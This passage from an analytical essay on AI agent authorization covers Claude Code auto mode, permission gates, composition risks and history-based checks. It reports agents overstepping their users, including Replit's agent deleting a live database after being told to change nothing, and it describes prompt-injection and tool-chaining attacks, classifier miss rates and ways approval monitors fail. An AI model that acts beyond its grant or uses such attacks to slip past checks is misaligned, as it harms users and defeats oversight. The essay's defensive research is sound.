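The first part may also cover more than Anthropic suggests. The user who loses 940 messages she wanted has lost access to information, whatever the agent's reasons. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a version of the AI company Perplexity's response to CAISI, counts unwanted file deletions and unintended emails and money transfers as integrity violations. It adds that these can happen without an attacker, through model errors or a faulty configuration.

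In Zhou and Zhang's terms, the agent that deleted the mail had permission to do so but went beyond the grant. The definition does not specify whether the permission or the grant makes an action lawful, so Anthropic's claim that these agents act with lawful authority is plausible but unsettled.

Anthropic's description of what the guidance emphasizes is better supported. Nelson and colleagues list seven example incidents, all involving an attacker. According to Anthropic, the detection advice concentrates on unauthorized access, stolen credentials and unusual network traffic, and an agent that uses valid credentials to pursue the wrong goal might produce none of these. Anthropic also points out that NIST's April 2024 draft guidance on generative AI named badly specified goals as a risk, and that the final version in July dropped the wording.

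CAISI had considered the problem, however. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the document Anthropic was answering, lists three kinds of risk: adversarial attacks, deliberately planted backdoors, and harmful behaviour by uncompromised models. It describes the last as a threat to confidentiality, availability or integrity. Its examples are models that pursue misaligned objectives or that satisfy the letter of an instruction while missing its purpose (specification gaming). Anthropic describes a more ordinary failure, in which an agent tries to do what the user asked but misjudges what that includes.

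A newer federal definition fits these cases more closely. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while organisations train or evaluate agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the practices use "SI", for "super intelligence", because a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

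According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define an "SI control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. Those measures must define the intended task scope or ensure human oversight. Because the definition includes implicit measures, the operator does not have to have written the limit down.

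The subscription renewal could meet the definition if it were significant enough, and the agencies give unauthorized financial transactions as an example. The email deletion is harder to classify, because the user did tell the agent to delete mail. The definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection because an adversary instructed them. This separates an agent's own misjudgement from manipulation, which a permission check cannot do. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but companies that deploy agents can also use them.

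### What other respondents told CAISI

In May 2026, CAISI published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement among respondents that agents present novel security threats, that these concerns are a barrier to adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

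The points agreed on at this level do not favour Anthropic's view over the case for more precise authorization. People who want existing access controls to take account of the task would accept them all, and so would people who think access controls cannot capture what a user wants.

Some individual responses are closer to Anthropic's position. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* calls for ways to detect and stop an agent that departs from its authorized purpose, even when its credentials are valid and its permissions legitimate. CRA (2026), an association for computing research, argues that an agent's risk depends heavily on who uses it, for what and in what context, and that this context is inherently unpredictable.

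The most detailed evidence comes from Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which describes tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Across more than 500 benchmark runs, the same agent often produced different outcomes when it repeated a task under identical conditions. In one illustration, an airline's customer service agent approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and refuses it in the other two. If the agent has permission to do either, a permission check would accept all five decisions, although at least two must be wrong. The researchers stress that an agent does not need misaligned objectives to cause this kind of harm.

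### Incidents in production

Real incidents can show whether ordinary least privilege would have been enough. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live production database after he had told it to make no more changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion, said it should never have been possible and announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones.

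The agent already had access to the live database, so it did not need to steal a credential. Least privilege would have prevented the deletion, because an agent told to change nothing does not need write access to live data. Lemkin had foreseen the danger well enough to forbid changes, but he did so only in the conversation, so the agent was still able to make them. The case therefore supports better enforcement of instructions at least as strongly as it supports better judgement by the agent.

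The Princeton researchers cite two other cases, both involving chatbots that could do little except answer questions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. That year, New York City's official chatbot gave different and incorrect answers to ten journalists who asked the same question.

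Least privilege would not have prevented either failure. The chatbots' only relevant permission was to answer the public, and removing it would have ended the service. Restricting the airline's chatbot to approved wording might have worked, but tool-level authorization does not usually control the content of answers.

These three cases differ, and they are too few to show which kind is more common. Security reports do not settle this either, because many concern failed controls. Li and colleagues, for example, discuss a vulnerability in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, that let an attacker run code on a user's machine after a single click. The attack did not depend on any decision by the model, so an agent with better judgement would have been just as exposed. Anthropic says the field invests too little in studying agents after deployment, and asks NIST to help companies share data on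 incidents and on how well different controls work.

### Asking, planning and flagging

If part of the risk lies in the agent's judgement, an organisation can try to improve that judgement or consult a person before the agent acts. Anthropic trains Claude to ask for clarification when it is unsure what the user wants. In the company's research on how people use its agents, Claude asked on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest ones. As tasks became more complex, Claude's requests for clarification increased faster than interruptions by users.

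Anthropic concludes that Claude is at least partly aware of its own uncertainty, but concedes that Claude may not always stop at the right moment. The 16.4% figure counts only the questions Claude asked, not the times it carried on when it should have asked.

The Princeton researchers, however, found that most of the agents they tested could not tell the tasks they would complete correctly from those they would fail. On open-ended tasks, this ability did not improve over 18 months of model releases ending in late 2025. Predicting failure is a different skill from detecting an ambiguous request, but both require an agent to have some awareness of its own limits. In the email example, a model that interprets the sentence literally may fail to detect the ambiguity and so not ask for clarification.

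Showing the user a plan before execution can expose a problem even if the model hasn't noticed it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Plan Mode in which it can read the code and ask questions but cannot change anything until it has presented a plan. If a plan for the email request included the line "delete 970 messages", the user would probably see the mistake at once.

The other examples would be harder to catch this way. A plan to add a note to a calendar invitation looks harmless to a user who doesn't know why the agent has no email access. An administrator may have set that restriction but does not see the plan. A plan for the salary task might list the documents to read without mentioning what the model could infer from them. The invoice agent might discover the expiring subscription only after the user had approved its plan.

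Anthropic acknowledges that plans have to be short enough for people to read, and expects this form of oversight to change as tasks get longer. Claude Cowork, its product for work other than coding, shows the user a list of subtasks while the agent runs. The user can step in at any point, but there is no longer a clear pause before the first action.

Anthropic also proposes that agents flag actions that are hard to undo, even when the user's instruction could be read as authorizing them. Its examples include deleting a production database, deleting files in bulk and writing to a large mailing list. A model can learn to flag such actions in training, or separate software can detect them. Tool suppliers can also mark a tool as destructive in its description. Anthropic considers none of these methods fully reliable and says its tests of models and monitors show "meaningful but incomplete coverage".

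Anthropic also sees a limit on what any model can do here, because the importance of an action often depends on context the model lacks. This is a serious problem for all the remedies, since Anthropic attributes the original harm to the same missing context. An agent that doesn't know salaries are confidential, or that a renewal has legal consequences, lacks the information it needs to decide to ask. Someone could supply that information in advance, but would have to foresee which facts might matter, much as a policy writer has to foresee which actions to forbid.

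Anthropic relies partly on judgement, but also recommends narrow tools and isolated environments. It warns that a security design that depends on perfect model behaviour will eventually fail. It also keeps approval prompts for individual actions as a backstop, although users may come to approve them without reading them.

### Unverifiable judgement and unlisted actions

Defenders of precise authorization can object that nobody can verify judgement the way they can verify a rule. Progent's solver can prove that a revised policy allows nothing new, but no comparable test exists for a model's sense of what a user wants. Li and colleagues say that systems driven by language models are less predictable and more opaque than conventional software, which makes it harder to list what might go wrong or prove that a system is safe. Their layered defences include deterministic policy enforcement for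 high-consequence actions.

An organisation can still test an agent's judgement by running the same tasks repeatedly. The Princeton researchers run each task five times and also vary the wording of requests, the format of data and the reliability of the tools. Such tests measure how often the agent fails, but five runs are unlikely to reveal a mistake that happens once in a thousand. The results also may not apply to the next model. The researchers found that larger models can be less consistent because they have more ways of approaching a task.

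The other objection is that many supposedly unforeseeable actions were merely unlisted. Calendar users know that guests can read invitations, and OpenAI expects conventional payment software to stop at the renewal. A team that asked whom each tool can reach and what it can commit the organisation to would probably have found both problems. Engineers in other fields already do this kind of review. Safety engineering has a category for harm without a malfunction, which NIST's cybersecurity guidance may lack. The Princeton researchers point to ISO/PAS 21448, a standard for cars that covers cases where every component works as designed and the vehicle is still unsafe.

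This objection is persuasive for the calendar message and the subscription, and more so for the Replit deletion, because the loss of a live database is one of the easiest risks to foresee. It is weaker as a general answer because an action is much easier to list once someone has described it, and a policy that refuses everything unlisted can also refuse much of the work that makes an agent useful. MetaPermit's heavy losses on open-ended tasks are an example.

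Verification also cannot show that a policy matches what the user had in mind. For the email request, a solver could prove that the agent can delete only messages in M ∪ P. The proof would be correct, but the user would still lose 940 messages she wanted to keep. To prevent that loss, the system would have to ask her which messages she meant or keep the deleted ones recoverable.

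## The case for limiting what an agent can complete on its own

A recoverable folder would protect the 940 messages even if nobody noticed that the request was ambiguous. Supporters of the third view want more controls like this. They assume that some permitted actions will be harmful, but they don't have to predict which ones.

The assumption is reasonable because agents make so many calls. Suppose the office assistant makes 200 calls on each of 250 working days, and one call in 10,000 is permitted but harmful. The expected number of harmful calls is five a year, and the chance of at least one is

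1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 99%.

If better policies or judgement made such calls ten times rarer, the chance would still be about 39%. These figures treat calls as independent, although in practice one misunderstanding can spoil several in a row. A limit on what the assistant can do reduces the loss in either case and stays in place when the organisation switches models.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a small test of four coding agents with and without a gate that enforced limits on their actions. With neutral instructions and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. When there was a gate, it denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. One agent, running on a DeepSeek model, kept trying an administrative function that purges calendar data, and the gate refused it seven times, whatever credentials the agent used. The numbers are too small to support much, and the result under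 the study's preset criteria was "no verdict".

In a hypothetical example from OpenAI, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a private code repository. The repository contains text instructing the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. The repository's policies should block both changes, and the agent can propose a fix but cannot merge it. OpenAI accepts that the agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, as long as the controls keep the harm from reaching production.

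### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

OpenAI's guide offers three measures of how much damage an agent could do. The **reachable surface** is everything open to the agent, including data, systems, actions and places it can send information. The **effective blast radius** is the harm the agent can still cause despite the organisation's enforced controls. The **maximum completed effect** is the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required.

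Suppose the office assistant can also open any web address, and the company then adds three controls. The manager must approve every email to an outside address. She must also approve any payment that takes the day's total above $2,000, whereas the old limit applied to each payment separately. The assistant's program may connect only to the company's mail, calendar and file services and to the payment provider.

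| Measure | Before the controls | After the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | The mailbox, the calendar, the shared drive, all listed suppliers and any email or web address | The same, except that the assistant can no longer open outside web addresses |
| Effective blast radius | Disclosure of any file to anyone, and repeated payments of up to $2,000 each | Disclosure through an email the manager wrongly approves or through a calendar invitation, payments of $2,000 a day, and larger ones she wrongly approves |
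| Maximum completed effect | The salary file goes to an outsider, or one confused run pays out $20,000 | The salary file goes to an outsider in a calendar invitation, or the assistant pays out $2,000 in a day |

The largest loss from a single run falls by a factor of ten, but the worst disclosure is the same as before. The agent can still send the printing firm a calendar invitation, because an invitation is not an email and goes through an approved service. Closing other routes does not reduce the maximum completed effect, which depends on the worst route still open. To reduce it, the company would have to require approval for any message that reaches an outsider, whichever tool sends it.

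Requiring a person to approve an agent's messages still leaves a risk of disclosure. In OpenAI's example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each reply limits what the agent sends, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may disclose them by another permitted route.

Letting the office assistant read the salary file can cause harm even if nobody sends the resulting draft. If an outside provider hosts the model, the salary data may have left the office as soon as the assistant opened the file. The assistant might also draft a message telling the printing firm that the budget is tight because of two recent pay rises, and the manager could approve it without realising that this detail came from a confidential file. If she is not entitled to know the salaries herself, the draft discloses confidential pay information to her before she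 can reject it. The company needs to restrict which files the assistant can open as well as which messages it can send.

### Low-risk tasks only, or more autonomy with review

In guidance from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping a process that has little value.

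Under this advice the office assistant could probably still book meetings, but it would lose the payment tool and access to any drive that holds salaries. One strength of the rule is that it doesn't depend on how well a model judges a request or how carefully a person reads a prompt. But someone still has to decide which tasks are low-risk, and the calendar looked harmless until an invitation disclosed the rival quotes. The advice is also stricter than current practice, since, according to the same document, agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

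Anthropic worries more about losing the efficiency that agents offer. It told CAISI that if a person must approve every action, "much of the efficiency benefit disappears", and the person might as well do the task. It would rather have people set the direction, review the results and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic agrees that the amount of protection should depend on what an agent can reach, so a coding assistant in a sandbox needs less than one that can change production systems. It also limits exposure when it releases a product. Its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, first went to about a thousand subscribers, and Anthropic used what it learned from them to build safeguards before releasing it to all paying users.

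Anthropic objects to requiring approval for every action, but containment does not require this. With the three controls above, the assistant could make dozens of calls while preparing for Thursday's meeting and interrupt the manager only once, for approval to write to the printing firm. The remaining disagreement is about sensitive and high-stakes tasks. The agencies would not give these to an agent, whereas Anthropic would allow some with suitable oversight.

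Whether that oversight is enough depends on how well the person decides at each stopping point. An approval prompt lowers the maximum completed effect by definition, even if the person approves everything, but the effective blast radius shrinks only if the person sometimes rejects actions that should not go ahead.

### How people approve and interrupt agents

Most of the published data on this question comes from Anthropic and covers its coding agent, Claude Code. Programmers are not typical office workers, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its agents can run with fewer interruptions.

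Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other developers built on its models. According to Blockchain News, new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so Anthropic thinks part of the change may reflect users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

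These figures are consistent with Anthropic's account, in which people stop approving each step and supervise the work as a whole instead. They do not show whether users interrupted the harmful turns. Interruption is also a poor safeguard against actions that take effect immediately, because an email, for example, may already have been sent by the time the user reacts.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company had earlier reported 93%. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so a high approval rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness. But many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) to run without asking, and a quarter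 of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

Anthropic commissioned a study to test whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts. While each of 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task in a test environment, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated approver, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

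Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have added little protection, since 110 dangerous commands would still have gone through, compared with 116 under auto mode alone.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Someone responsible for a company's live database might read a prompt more carefully. The result is therefore good evidence about routine prompts but weaker evidence about rare, serious decisions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

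Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated the severity of any harm and judged whether the user had asked for the action. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

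Users seem to pay more attention to an agent's plan than to individual permission requests, rejecting 39% of plans but only 3% of requests. Some plan rejections must reflect a dislike of the proposed design, so the 39% figure does not measure how often users detect harm. Still, the difference suggests asking users for fewer decisions and describing what the work will change. For the office assistant, one question about sending a named file to the printing firm would probably be more useful than twenty questions about opening files.

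### What automated approval catches

In the automated approver described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that can only read or search run without further checks, as do actions that match a user's narrow permission rules. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because developers can review them through version control, which records successive versions of the code. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow them.

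The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot influence the classifier towards approval, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to a second stage, which reasons about the case before deciding. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system stops and asks the user.

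The second stage blocks fewer harmless actions but allows more dangerous ones. Among 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full system blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions allowed from 6.6% to 17%. Because the sample is so small, the full system's true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

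In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The control was supposed to work without determining what the user wanted, but it still depends on that judgement, which the second view treats as central.

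*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested auto mode on requests that were clear in purpose but often vague about their targets. Its 128 prompts covered four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. A prompt might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" in an environment that also contained similar jobs for other tickets or shared work. Fixed rules determined which targets the user had authorized.

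Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were unsafe under the rules, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, or 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Auto mode also blocked 19.8% of the safe actions.

The classifier did not check 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) because they were edits to project files, and 51 of those edits were unsafe. Some project files in this test recorded the state of jobs and storage, so editing them could do more than change code. This weakened the argument that developers can review such edits later. The classifier checked the other 160 actions and allowed 70.3% of the unsafe ones.

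| Test of auto mode | Sample | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' ordinary calls | 10,000 calls | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, real cases of overreach | 52 actions | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, simulated attempts to send data out | 1,000 attempts | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, commands from the tester study | 1,053 commands | 11% | Not measured |
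| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier saw | 160 actions | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The rates range from 5.7% to 81.0% mostly because the tests differed in content. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side, and they say their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. They used one agent model, ran each prompt once and had another model label the actions. A human checker agreed with 44 of 50 labels. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a destination is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work, so the current version may perform differently.

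In the study, auto mode missed a larger share of unsafe actions when the request named one target than when it covered a wide range, although the mix of tasks explains part of this. The study suggests that the classifier responds to how sweeping a command looks and does not check whether the user authorized each target. A $1,900 payment to the wrong supplier would be a similar mistake because it would look small and ordinary. When an organisation calculates its maximum completed effect, it can count the classifier as the next independent decision only for actions the classifier examines.

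### Running a command before approving it

Some of these errors occur because the approver must judge an action from its text. A command such as "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but the project's settings determine what it removes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each shell command before deciding whether to keep the result.

Before running an agent's command, Caper saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace. It then runs the command and records which files changed, which protected files the command read and which network connections it attempted. Caper sends a short report of these effects to a model that acts as approver. If the approver accepts the effects, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something safer.

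On 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of development requests that can lead to harm, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems. Wu and colleagues also built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites files, and paired each with a harmless version. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with the other systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions. Each system ran each task once. One of the existing systems, Auto mode, was tested with a different classifier model, so its result does not describe Anthropic's own service.

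Caper can restore only the workspace. It cannot retrieve data that has left, so the researchers disabled outside network access during the tests. That restriction is reasonable for many coding tasks, but the office assistant's job is to send emails and pay bills. Its company could instead delay the emails and payments, which helps only if someone checks them before they go out. A payment scheduled for the next morning is easy to cancel overnight, and holding an email for ten minutes gives the manager time to notice a wrong recipient.

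### Disclosures, small harms and late discovery

Limits work best for money, because a smaller payment means a smaller loss. The harm from a disclosure depends less on its size. A cap on how much text the assistant may send would stop it from sending the entire shared drive, but the assistant could still reveal a colleague's salary in one sentence. The company could ask the recipient to delete the message, but that wouldn't make them forget the salary.

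Small harms can also add up without reaching any limit. Suppose the assistant misreads a recurring invoice and wrongly pays $2,000 every working day, and the company reviews its accounts once a month. After 21 working days it has lost

$2,000 × 21 = $42,000,

which is more than twice the $20,000 that one confused run could have cost before the daily cap. Without the cap, the loss could have been larger still. A monthly limit of $6,000 would reduce it, but would also hold up legitimate bills in a busy month. If several agents can draw on the account, the limit has to apply to the account, or each agent will bring its own allowance. OpenAI recommends enforceable limits on repeated actions and on delegation for this reason. Limits of that kind are harder to set for harms without a price, such as fifty slightly misleading replies to customers.

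An action can often be reversed only for a limited time. If a mail system permanently removes deleted messages after 30 days and the user first looks for a missing message on day 45, it can no longer be recovered. Some actions also make damage less likely to be discovered later. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security updates and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The organisation loses records it might need to detect other damage. Keeping a copy of the logs where the agent cannot alter it would preserve those records.

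An agent's memory can delay harm. Anthropic warns that an agent may save a mistaken inference, treat it as settled and act on it long after the original source is gone. The office assistant might note, after one invoice, that the manager always accepts delivery charges. Months later it could still be paying charges she would have disputed, each well under the cap. Suspending the assistant would stop further payments, but someone would still have to check the old invoices for errors.

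## Whether harmful combinations of permitted tools can be caught

A daily cap on payments works because the system records what the assistant has already spent. Most permission checks keep no record of earlier actions. When the assistant opens the salary file, the file service checks that it may read the shared drive. When it emails the salaries to a supplier ten minutes later, the mail service checks that it may send email. Both checks are correct, but neither detects that the two actions together send salary data outside the company.

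Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, calls this a composition risk. A check applied to one call at a time can guarantee there is no leak only by blocking one of the two calls. But the assistant may need the salary file for a budget report and email to contact the printing firm. The company needs a rule that covers the two calls together, because blocking either one outright would stop legitimate work.

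Limits on quantity raise the same problem. In Zhou and Zhang's example of the two purchasing agents, the user's limit of one applies to both agents' purchases combined, but neither agent's check adds them up.

A sequence of permitted actions can also do damage without disclosing or buying anything. In an example from *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), an agent compresses a document to save space, deletes the original because a compressed copy exists, and then clears out old archives. Each step looks like ordinary housekeeping, but together they leave no copy of the document.

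### How many combinations there are

With 20 tools, there are 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs of different tools and 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ordered triples. At a minute each, a reviewer would need a little over six hours for the pairs and 114 hours for the triples. A 21st tool would add 40 pairs. These counts exclude repeated use of the same tool, such as ten payments in a row.

Tagging each tool by its main effect and reviewing pairs of tags is quicker than reviewing every pair of tools. Four tags, such as "reads private data", "reads outside content", "changes records" and "sends data out", give 16 ordered pairs, including a tag followed by itself. If eight tools read private data and three send data out, a single rule against sending data out after reading private data covers 24 pairs of tools.

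Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, used a similar method on the simulated office in AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent. The office has 32 tools and therefore 992 ordered pairs of tools. Muruaga sorted the tools into eight classes and then had to forbid only seven pairs of classes and eight longer sequences. The number of rules depends on how many outcomes the organisation wants to prevent, so a new tool often only has to be assigned to a class.

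Tagging saves this work by ignoring most differences between calls. A lunch menu and a salary file on the same drive get the same tag, so a rule that stops the assistant from emailing the salaries also stops it from emailing the menu. The calendar tool is hard to tag because it changes a record and also sends text to guests. If it is tagged only as changing a record, the assistant can use it to leak the rival quotes. If it has both tags, the rule blocks every calendar entry made after a private read, including entries with no guests.

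In Muruaga's tests on Agent Security Bench, 60 of 200 attacks designed to be stealthy got through because two types of tool that export data had the tag for writing instead of the one for sending. An existing rule would have stopped those attacks if the tags had been right.

A missing rule can be just as damaging. InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, includes 544 attempts to steal data. Muruaga's full list of forbidden pairs blocked all of them, but after he removed one pair, 39.9% succeeded.

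### Whether models notice harmful sequences

Organisations would have less need for such lists if models could recognise a harmful sequence themselves. Two studies have tested whether models can do this, using a malicious user who leads an agent through steps that look harmless.

Li, He and colleagues tested eight models on 483 cases in simulated banking, travel, office and other settings. When the user could make up to three attempts at the final step, the agents completed the harmful task in 91.2% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 77.8% for Magistral Small to 95.0% for GPT-4.1-mini, and the agents rarely refused.

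The sequence explains only part of that success. On 390 of the cases, the researchers also asked for the harmful result in a single message, which worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full sequence. The models therefore took many of the harmful final steps without any build-up, and spreading the task over several steps added about 22 percentage points.

The success rate was also much lower under more realistic conditions. In a test on 32 tasks with working file and browser tools, the attacker could see descriptions of the tools but not the data behind them. The prepared sequences succeeded in 35.5% of cases, and improvised attacks in 12.5%.

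Li, He and colleagues then added safety instructions to GPT-4.1. The instruction that worked best at first told the agent to weigh harms against benefits before each tool call. It reduced the attack success rate on the first attempt from 87.4% to 58.6%, but the rate rose back to 86.7% by the third attempt. Guidelines drawn from earlier attacks were more effective by the end, with a final rate of 78.1%.

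*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 644 cases covering five kinds of long attack, including tool chaining. Chaining succeeded in 73.3% of cases with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 96.3% with Qwen-3. Other approaches worked far less often against Claude. For example, attempts to persuade it to carry out the whole harmful task succeeded in 27.2% of cases.

The researchers also tried two general defences against chaining. With a safety reminder in the agent's instructions, 57.9% to 82.4% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the model. With Llama Guard, a classifier that looks for hostile requests, 46.7% to 66.5% succeeded.

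All the models in both studies are now out of date. Those in STAC date from 2024 and 2025. AgentLAB appeared in February 2026 and includes the then-recent GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but their developers have since released newer models. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about current agents.

Every defence the two studies tried was either an instruction to the model or a classifier that reads text. Neither study tested a check outside the model that takes account of earlier calls. The results show that these models often missed harmful sequences, but they leave open whether other controls could catch them.

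### Checks that remember earlier calls

History-based checks are much older than AI agents. The Brewer-Nash policy of 1989, also known as the Chinese Wall, groups information by conflicts of interest and limits what people may open based on what they have already opened. For example, a consultant could read the files of either of two rival banks, but after reading one bank's files could not open the other's.

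Muruaga applies the idea to classes of action. A program outside the model records which classes an agent has used in the current session. Before each call, the program checks whether the call's class would form a forbidden pair with one already recorded. Rules for longer sequences also take order into account. They can catch an agent that reads a confidential file, copies the contents into another document and then shares it internally, even if no two of those steps form a forbidden pair.

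Muruaga proves that this works if every outcome the organisation wants to prevent requires at least one pair of actions on the forbidden list. Once either action in a pair is on record, the program refuses the other, so no sequence of permitted calls can produce the outcome.

The proof assumes a complete list and a system that handles one call at a time. If one agent reads the file while another sends the email, both calls could pass before the program has recorded either.

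Muruaga tested the checks by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results did not depend on whether a model would misbehave. Across 609 combinations of task and attack on AgentDojo, attempts to send data or money out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the checks, depending on the type, and in none with them. Eighteen attacks of other kinds still worked. Twelve of these created calendar events, which the checks could not distinguish from the write operations that the user's task required.

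The protection also kept the agent from completing some legitimate tasks. In separate runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. On office tasks, completion dropped from 96.2% to 81.5% without approvals and to 86.7% with them.

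In a direct comparison, Progent with hand-written policies also allowed no attacks and completed a similar share of tasks, although its rules apply to each call separately. The AgentDojo results therefore don't show that tracking earlier calls adds protection to a well-written policy. This may be because AgentDojo's attacks often end in a call that looks wrong on its own, such as a payment to a stranger.

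Pair rules are hardest to apply when the user wants the forbidden combination. If the manager asks the assistant to email a quote to the printing firm, the assistant has to read a private file and send something out. Muruaga lets a task description, fixed before the session starts, lift a pair restriction. But the rule then no longer stops the assistant from emailing the salary file, unless the description also limits which files the assistant may open.

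The record also covers only one session, so an agent with long-term memory could read the salary file on Monday, save a note and email the figure on Tuesday without being caught. In one of Muruaga's tests, an attack split between two sessions got through.

### Following influence through a graph

When several agents work at once, a simple list of past actions can link unrelated calls. FORGE, the system described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), uses a graph instead. Each message, tool call and result is a point, with an arrow to every later event it may have influenced. Before an agent acts, FORGE follows the arrows back from the proposed action and applies the organisation's rules to the events it finds.

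In the researchers' main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document, which contains planted instructions. FORGE marks the document as untrusted. The agent then opens an internal file, which FORGE marks as sensitive, and tries to send an email outside the company. Marks spread along the arrows, so the email inherits both. The rule is

block(a) if outside_send(a) and untrusted(a) and sensitive(a),

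so FORGE stops the email. If a second agent had read the internal file and passed nothing to the first, the email would carry only the "untrusted" mark and would go through.

Palumbo and colleagues ran this scenario five times with GPT-4.1-mini. When the only protection was an instruction not to leak data, the agent sent top-secret plans to the attacker every time. With the rule in force, it never sent them and still completed the harmless version of the task in all five runs.

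The rule would be less useful against honest mistakes. Suppose the assistant reads only the company's own files and mistakenly includes a salary in an email to the printing firm. Nothing untrusted has influenced the email, so the rule allows it. Removing the "untrusted" condition would catch the mistake, but it would also block every outside email the assistant writes after opening a sensitive file, because FORGE treats everything a model writes as dependent on everything earlier in the conversation.

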